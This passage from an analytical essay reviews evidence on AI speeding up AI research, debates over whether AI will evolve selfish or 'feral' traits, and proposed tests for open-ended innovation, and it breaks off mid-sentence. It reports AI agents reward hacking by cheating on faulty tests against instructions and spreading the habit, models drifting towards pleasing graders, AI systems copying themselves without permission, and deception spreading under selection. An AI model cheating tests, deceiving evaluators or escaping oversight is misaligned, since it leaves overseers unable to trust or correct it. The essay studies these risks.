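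METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Past scaling would suggest that the reductions should get smaller, because each tenfold increase in computation removes a similar fraction of the loss that training can still remove. Better algorithms or data are the likely explanation for the faster decline.

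However, the comparison is with an unusually slow period. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The rapid fall in loss began with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

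OpenAI proposed perplexity as a common measure for limiting how fast companies advance. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), publishing the company's own figures and arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that companies could easily game it and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. These are good reasons not to use perplexity as a measure of total capability, but they do much less to weaken the evidence that OpenAI got better at pretraining in 2026.

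### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

All these measures would also improve if companies bought more chips and hired more people. The most thorough attempt to separate the causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

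METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. A burst of hiring, a store of new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

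Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warnings that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks and that low scores for earlier models may have exaggerated it. The trend also relies on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

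*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the 80% figure leaves out an important input, the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This follows roughly from Greenblatt's formula, in which labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain when labour and computation grow by the same factor, and 55% of 80% is 44%. AI may still have caused the rest indirectly by making the extra chips worth buying, but that part of the growth lasts only as long as the company can get more chips.

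The researchers themselves report much larger effects. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a real doubling of research effort would meet the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead on the index. But if researchers were really 12 times as productive, then by Greenblatt's formula, progress would be almost four times as fast even without extra computation. The measured speed-up was about half that, at 1.9 times. Part of the gap may arise because the measured figure is an average over a year and the best model was new, but the researchers' estimates are probably also too high.

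Other evidence suggests more modest productivity gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

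Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a separate feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This loop can speed up progress even if AI does no research, though it is slower than a software loop because chips take time to build.

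Even a reliable estimate of AI's share would not show whether each improvement speeds up the next, because AI could double the pace of research once and never speed it up again. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, whose growth depends on how many new infections each infection causes. The equivalent number for AI is the research gain from each improvement, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next model and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements amplify one another. In the basic model, more chips or researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress does not prove that growth is self-sustaining. Growth can also become self-sustaining before anyone notices a change of pace.

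In Burtsev's model, improvements feed back into research only when the next AI model is ready, so a gain can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle, however much research the company does in between. Companies can reach the threshold together even if none would reach it alone. For example, if each of two companies has a number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the total is 1.1. The amplification can end if research later gets harder faster than the gains increase.

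### Forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI's post on perplexity makes a similar comparison, saying that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

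AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil's earlier work suggests some reasons for caution. A 2024 survey of research productivity found that software progress does not keep speeding itself up without some additional feedback, and a 2025 essay on automating software engineering argued that a lack of good data could hold AI back.

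Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research resembles mathematics. A proof checker can check a proof almost instantly with little computation, while testing a new way to train a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. AI's results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that it can produce excellent ideas, but weak evidence of how quickly anyone can find out which training ideas work.

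Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2. METR's *Notes* include a simple model from February 2026 that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic says its models can't yet do this and may never do so.

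### Limits on chips, energy and money

The world's supply of computing power for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so these runs take a growing share of the total. If they grew 4.5-fold a year, their share would rise by 36% a year, or 22-fold in a decade, which can't continue for long. Once the share stops rising, training can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition has also become an obstacle, leading developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

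Money is another limit. An industry that spends 0.5% of the world's economic output and triples its spending every year would need more than the world's entire output within five years. Spending could keep growing at that pace for longer only if AI made the rest of the economy grow much faster, which would require AI that is useful well beyond AI research.

A process confined to software would not need new factories, power stations or investment, because it would get more out of existing chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to about two years' growth in the supply of chips. But the process would still have to share those chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas, and wait for training runs to finish. Efficiency is also limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better, and further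 gains have to come from algorithms that need fewer operations.

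## Why open-ended innovation in AI could be dangerous

An AI system that keeps innovating is dangerous only if it behaves in ways that harm people and they cannot stop it in time. A program that went on proving new theorems forever, for example, might never hurt anyone. There are two main arguments that innovation could lead to danger. One is that competition between AI systems favours those that spread at people's expense. The other is that a system that keeps gaining abilities will outgrow the training that made it behave well.

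### Competition and selfish traits

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the main force that shapes AI. "Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads an organism's or AI system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the motive. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would not last, because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

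Hendrycks expects AI to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because companies will run many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that work best. Even a model trained from scratch inherits designs, data and training environments that worked before. Generations could also be very short, perhaps minutes rather than decades.

Companies' choices could spread selfish AI even if nobody wants it. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival only tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents can also break the law, so they will make more money whenever that is profitable, and other companies will copy them. Similarly, an agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than an equally good one that isn't, so it is more likely to stay in use.

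Hendrycks argues that competition has already made AI harder to understand. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later switched to deep learning, which works better but is much more opaque. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could weaken competitive pressure, but without it he expects careful developers to lose to careless ones.

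### The comparison with domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many obedient and gentle animals. When a dog attacks people, breeders kill it or stop it from reproducing, so selfish behaviour lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

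They base this distinction on the "Darwinian spaces" of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately they copy themselves and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild in several ways.

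| Dimension | Typical wild population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Small, undirected changes | Often large changes that engineers design |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | No foresight | People decide what to develop and release |

Selection matters most for Boudry and Friederich's argument. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, current AI is domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated does not mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

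They also deny that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided unsafe airlines and regulators set standards. Nuclear power became safer too. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well. But for most of history, breeders selected for the traits they wanted without knowing anything about DNA.

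The comparison with aviation is reassuring only about failures that people can see. A plane crash becomes public, and the airline suffers for it. If an agent secretly breaks the law, its owner may profit while someone else is harmed. People who control agents' reproduction can select against selfishness only if they can detect it.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people who judge it. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, and that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers acting against it. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary explanation, but deception could also arise in other ways, which they leave aside.

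### The debate in *PNAS*

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's 2026 paper on evolvable AI in *PNAS* describes a breeder setting, which closely resembles a domesticated population, and an ecosystem setting, which closely resembles a feral one. The paper's abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, states that selfish replication in ecosystem settings reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes their view that evolvable AI might become risky long before it reaches human-level intelligence.

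Their main objection to the comparison with domestication is that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control. This shows that ability does not create a wish to dominate, but a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that gets better at working around obstacles in software is also learning skills that could help it get around controls, which would make it harder to stop if it acquired a harmful goal.

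Müller and his co-authors also argue that nobody controls all the selection. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some users will choose versions that evade filters or carry out attacks. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and breeders who shaped medieval crops and dogs. He argues that the users' different preferences should produce many kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind, and that any harm would come from human purposes. This is a good reason not to expect every lineage to become selfish, but an AI attack would hurt its victims about as much whether the AI's traits came from blind selection or from a criminal's choices.

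The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem setting. Boudry objects, rightly in this case, that people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring.

The exchange of code between lineages makes AI evolution less Darwinian in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but could also make it faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this exchange to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. An AI system might similarly look for the code it needs to replicate itself and add it to its own.

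In a *PNAS* commentary, Boudry summarized the case that AI remains domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied on five points, and Boudry answered most of them in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues think that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can also be deadly, since opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, but accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify special caution.

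*Testing.* Developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, so Müller and colleagues warn that tests could miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that animal breeders have always worked this way. But AI can be deployed on a very different scale. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If a million copies then each do one task a day, they will fail about 1,000 times a day.

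*Deception.* Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model gains nothing by fooling someone, whereas a moth's misleading wing pattern helps spread the moth's genes. But Boudry overlooks training, which makes answers that fool the evaluator more common and so selects for deceptive behaviour even if no system has an interest in its own survival.

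Tests have shown that some AI systems can copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues say this ability could make an ecosystem setting possible, even though the ability did not evolve.

The original paper drew a comparison with COVID-19 by asking whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues explained that they meant that people knew before the pandemic the routes by which new diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

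*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, shows that domestication can be reversed. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them, and agrees with Müller and his co-authors that attempts to eliminate them would favour those best at escaping. The same happens when antibiotics leave resistant bacteria alive.

Boudry expects the result to be a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have not destroyed the internet, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry mentions one exception, that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI would have a harder time because it would face domesticated AI as well as people. The exception may be the most relevant precedent because it involves a much more intelligent competitor, and Boudry's answer works only if the domesticated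 systems are both capable and trustworthy.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh say regulators need measurable thresholds to tell breeder and ecosystem settings apart.

### A mathematical model of AI that designs its successors

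Control over reproduction might not be enough even when people act as breeders. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris studies a population of AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide each program's fitness, which is the amount of computation its successors receive.

Harris starts from the Price equation, which the section on selection used to calculate how traits spread during training. When the trait is fitness itself, the equation becomes

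change in mean fitness = Var(f)/f̄ + average change due to redesign

where f is fitness, f̄ is its mean and Var(f) is its variance. The average in the last term gives more weight to programs with more offspring. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so selection alone raises the mean by 0.5, to 2.5. But if every program designs successors that are one point less fit than itself, the mean falls to 1.5.

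When offspring are exact copies, selection never lowers mean fitness. But an AI system could redesign its successors completely in one generation, and those changes might greatly reduce mean fitness. Harris models this as an endlessly branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise, and it can fall to zero if each program designs a slightly worse successor.

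A lineage's long-run success therefore depends on how good its members are at designing successors. Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run. If a lineage starts with a size of 1 and has size Z(s) after s generations, its exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Suppose program X has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Each starts with one copy.

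| Generations | Size of X's lineage | Size of Y's lineage | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 9% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 0.3% |

X looks better at first, but its lineage exponent is 1 and Y's is 2, so Y's descendants take over.

Harris proves that mean fitness approaches the highest level the population can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve good designs, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does.

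For example, suppose a program with a fitness of 2 produces 10% locked copies and 90% new designs, and the new designs and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. Mean fitness drops from 2 to 1.1 in the next generation. The locked copies then double each generation, while the others only replace themselves. Mean fitness recovers to 1.64 after four more generations and 1.99 after ten. Without the locked copies, it would have fallen to 1 and stayed there.

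A weaker condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This sets a lower bound on the lineage's long-run growth, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

The result most relevant to safety is about programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge them. If the two parts are inherited independently and the conditions above hold, evolution pushes both to their highest reachable levels. For example, suppose honest programs have a fitness of 5, deception adds 1, and all programs simply copy themselves. If 1% of programs are deceptive at first, about half are deceptive after 25 generations and 99% after 50.

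People control reproduction throughout this model, so the model weakens the assurance that domestication offers. But it assumes that people never change how they judge programs, whereas Boudry expects companies to retrain AI models that deceive. If companies do, whether deception spreads would depend on how often people catch it. If successful deception adds 1 to a program's fitness and getting caught subtracts 5, deception raises fitness on average as long as people catch it less than one time in six.

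Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. The model is very simplified, since programs in it can't communicate, combine their code or change their strategy in response to people or to each other. High average fitness would not guarantee safety if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

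### When new abilities outgrow old values

The other argument applies even to a single AI system with no competitors. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who described the "sharp left turn" in 2022, expects that when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve, its good behaviour will not keep up. If a system has a false belief about engineering, its machines won't work, whatever it is trying to build, and those failures help correct the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that is slightly wrong, and a more capable system will pursue that goal more effectively.

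Steven Byrnes uses the same term for the point at which AI begins open-ended learning without outside help. By this definition, open-ended innovation itself puts good behaviour at risk, because it keeps changing what the system knows and can do, though not necessarily suddenly.

Byrnes illustrates the problem with Ev, an imaginary designer who stands in for evolution. Ev wants people to have as many descendants as possible, so she gives them simple drives, such as desires for food, comfort and sex. This works while people have few options. Then they accumulate knowledge for thousands of years and invent contraception. Their brains and drives are still much the same, but their behaviour no longer serves Ev's purpose.

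Something similar could happen to an AI system trained to be honest. Its training might teach it never to make false statements. If it later discovered that it could lead people to almost any conclusion by choosing which true facts to mention, its training might not stop it from doing so.

One reply is that human values survived this innovation well. People still love their children and enjoy food and company, and many now also care about strangers and animals. People never had Ev's goal in the first place. Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in far more detail than Ev could, and language models already understand human values quite well.

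The survival of human values is less comforting from Ev's position, which developers share. They want the AI to serve their purposes, not just to keep whatever values its training happened to produce. Byrnes also distinguishes understanding what people want from being motivated by it. Training can separate the two, as shown by OpenAI's o3, whose later versions sided more with the grader than with users.

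The other reply is that developers can supervise AI throughout its development by inspecting, testing and retraining models. Ev, by contrast, never looked inside anyone's brain or corrected her design. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can fix problems while they are still small.

Byrnes answers that this holds only while developers supply each improvement. If AI learned by itself, as people have, its abilities could change a lot between inspections. Developers might also have to rely on the AI to explain the consequences of its plans, and it could make the same plan sound good or bad.

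Supervision works less well when a system's abilities grow quickly between checks, or when people don't fully understand what the checks find. The record of supervision so far is only weak evidence, because developers have not yet had to supervise a system that keeps expanding its own understanding in every field.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Checks on individual models can also miss behaviour that appears only in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that only code written to cheat could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

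When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier submissions, the share that cheated was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work. Even before there were any submissions to see, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this early cheating to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

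Agents can still copy a cheat after a reviewer rejects it, because it shows them a method that passes the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and two after a second.

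Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The agents' weights never changed, so the behaviour spread without any AI system reproducing. Domestication gives people control over which models get made, but it does not prevent this kind of spread. The spread did have clear limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated, so little of the habit passed on.

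Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that developers can prevent cheating, though Vaid could not establish what made the difference. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which misbehaviour seems to have spread through a group of agents, although the affected agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

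## Which tests could settle the question, and why it is still open

No experiment has shown whether present training methods can produce open-ended innovation. If they can, the dangers of such innovation are much more pressing. Five tests would help answer the question, and researchers have tried partial versions of all of them.

### A sealed run

The most direct test would be to freeze the data, tasks and code supplied by people, cut the AI system off from people and the internet, and give it nothing more except computation. The system could still write tasks, train new versions and change its own copy of the code. Researchers would have to choose a measure of novelty beforehand, since some measures of open-endedness give trivial processes a high score.

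Gong and colleagues use the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates its own tasks, obtains its own feedback, and proposes, selects and installs its own updates without outside intervention. Existing systems close only part of the loop. Absolute Zero wrote its own programming puzzles but used a training method set by people. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but its model's weights stayed the same and people chose the benchmarks.

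If a sealed system kept producing new kinds of working things at an increasing rate, the present ingredients would be sufficient, at least for a system that starts from what people already know. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either a missing ingredient or too little computation. Running the test at several scales would help tell these apart. If three runs, each with ten times the computation of the last, produced 40, 80 and 160 new kinds of result before stalling, computation would probably be the limit. Results of 40, 44 and 45 would suggest that the limit is something else.

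A fully positive result might itself be dangerous. The system would have to run without human intervention until it had gone well beyond what its makers understood, and Steven Byrnes expects supervision to fail under those conditions. The system might also escape its sealed environment. Müller and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Researchers could limit the risk by using a small model or stopping the run early, but a plateau in a small model would be weak evidence about larger ones, and an early stop would leave open whether the innovation would have continued.

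### Removing one ingredient at a time

Researchers could also take ingredients away and measure the effect. They could reduce variation by lowering the temperature, remove selection by giving rewards at random, and remove accumulation by deleting the system's memory and archive after each task. To block growth, they could make the system do all its research with an old model, even as its newer models improved. They would have to run each version at several scales, because an ingredient may matter only above a certain level of ability. In the Pokémon experiments, for example, editable notes helped Google's strongest model and hurt its weakest.

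Testing at several scales takes a lot of computation. Suppose researchers test the full system and four reduced versions three times each, at scales that use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation per run. The 15 runs at each scale would total 1,665 units, nearly 17 times as much as a single run at the largest scale. The experiments that removed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine used only one scale.

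If removing an ingredient always causes a plateau, the ingredient is probably necessary. If the damage shrinks as scale grows, more computation can partly replace the ingredient. But removal can't reveal an ingredient that no version of the system has. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suspects that some ideas are missing in this way, and to find one, someone would have to guess what it was and add it.

### Training only on old text

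In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to El País's *El test de Einstein* (2026), Hassabis expects an AI system to pass within the next decade.

A model trained only on text from before a discovery could not have copied it. With ordinary models, possible copying is the main difficulty in judging originality. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore train historical models from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists two of the larger English and multilingual projects.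 A third project, talkie, is larger still.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The results so far are mostly negative. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. He gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually failed and often just imitated the language of old physics texts.

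Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran a test that is easier to score. They showed their historical model a few programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after the model's training cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. Even with 100 attempts per problem, it did far worse than a model with the same design trained on the modern web. The historical model's correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, it turned a function that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger historical models did slightly better than smaller ones.

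Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. An article on talkie in The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Despite a filter for such material, talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this leakage with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later text got in. Later knowledge could also enter after pretraining, since talkie was trained to follow instructions with a modern Claude model as its judge.

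These models are also tiny by current standards. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token, which gives about 2 × 10^22 operations for talkie. GPT-6 Astra used almost 50,000 times as much. Better scanning would help, because talkie's team found that training on text from standard scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same computation. But the supply of old text is limited. The team estimated that it could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. Hassabis's test may therefore be impossible at the scale of today's best models unless such models can learn from much less text.

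Failure at a small scale can be explained in opposite ways. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if it were given them. A useful control would therefore be to give those assumptions to a historical model. If it still can't derive the theory, its failure on the full test isn't evidence about abduction in particular.

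An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports Zahavy's doubts, though on a smaller problem. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but the team looked for the law behind its predictions and found a different, incorrect one for each system.

A success would need careful checking too. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's speculations happens to resemble a later discovery. A judge who knows how history turned out and reads 5,000 of them will find about five matches. So the model should have to pick its best ideas itself before anyone compares them with the historical record. To test for open-endedness, researchers would also have to add the model's discoveries to its training data and see whether it went on to make others, because one rediscovery would not be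 enough evidence.

Another approach starts with a modern model and removes one piece of knowledge. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes making a model forget a result and everything that leads directly to it, then asking it to derive the result again from what remains. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this on well-known algorithms, with different levels of hints. This method allows much larger models than training on historical text does, but it is hard to decide what the model should forget. Benson-Tilsen once suggested removing angular momentum, but later called the example confused. It was unclear whether the cross product, a mathematical operation now used to define angular momentum, would also have to be removed.

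### Whether people adopt AI's concepts

Both sides of the dispute about originality care about new concepts, which scientists already judge by whether other people use them. Researchers could record each concept that first appeared in a model's reasoning and count how many people with no part in the original work later built on it. They could then compare these counts with those for concepts that people introduced in the same field and year. If AI's concepts spread about as widely and models kept producing new ones, that would be strong evidence of divergence.

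The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the best-known candidate. Mullainathan calls it a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. The model also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, however. The proof dates from May 2026, which is too recent for citations to show much.

Low adoption would not prove that the concepts were missing, since people may fail to understand them. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer follow. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a book excerpt in MIT Technology Review, describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to bridge such a gap in chess. Kim extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people and checked that a weaker network could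 learn them. She then gave grandmasters puzzles based on positions from games in which AlphaZero had used the concepts. The grandmasters got better at solving them, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. So AlphaZero had concepts that people had not adopted because nobody had extracted them. Kim warns that science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle.

### Measuring AI's share of research progress

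The remaining test would measure whether AI's help with research grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model, last year's model or none, give every team the same number of chips, and compare their progress. One trial would show only how much AI helps, so the company would have to repeat it with each new generation. If AI raised output by 50% one year and 55% the next, feedback would be weak. A rise from 50% to 150% would be much stronger evidence of self-acceleration.

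A trial that randomly denied some research teams their company's best model would need many projects, because important discoveries are rare. A company in a race also has little reason to withhold its best model from its own researchers. The closest attempt, METR's study of Anthropic, compared periods of time instead of randomly chosen teams, so people can still dispute how much of the speed-up came from extra computation for experiments.

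### Why a plateau settles so little

Human input is part of every current success. In mathematics, for example, people chose the problems and built the tools that check proofs. Nobody knows how much AI would achieve without such help. AI companies hold most of the evidence on this, such as records of failed runs and of the work that staff put into each model, but publish little of it. Müller and colleagues cite this lack of transparency as one reason to distrust confident forecasts of timing in either direction.

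Even good data from a run that stalled would move a reasonable person less than one might expect. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that the present ingredients are sufficient with enough computation. If they are insufficient, a test run has a 90% chance of reaching a plateau. If they are sufficient but the run is too small, the chance is still 60%. After a plateau, the probability that the ingredients are sufficient is

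(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

A run that kept innovating would raise the probability to 80%. Other results would change it as follows:

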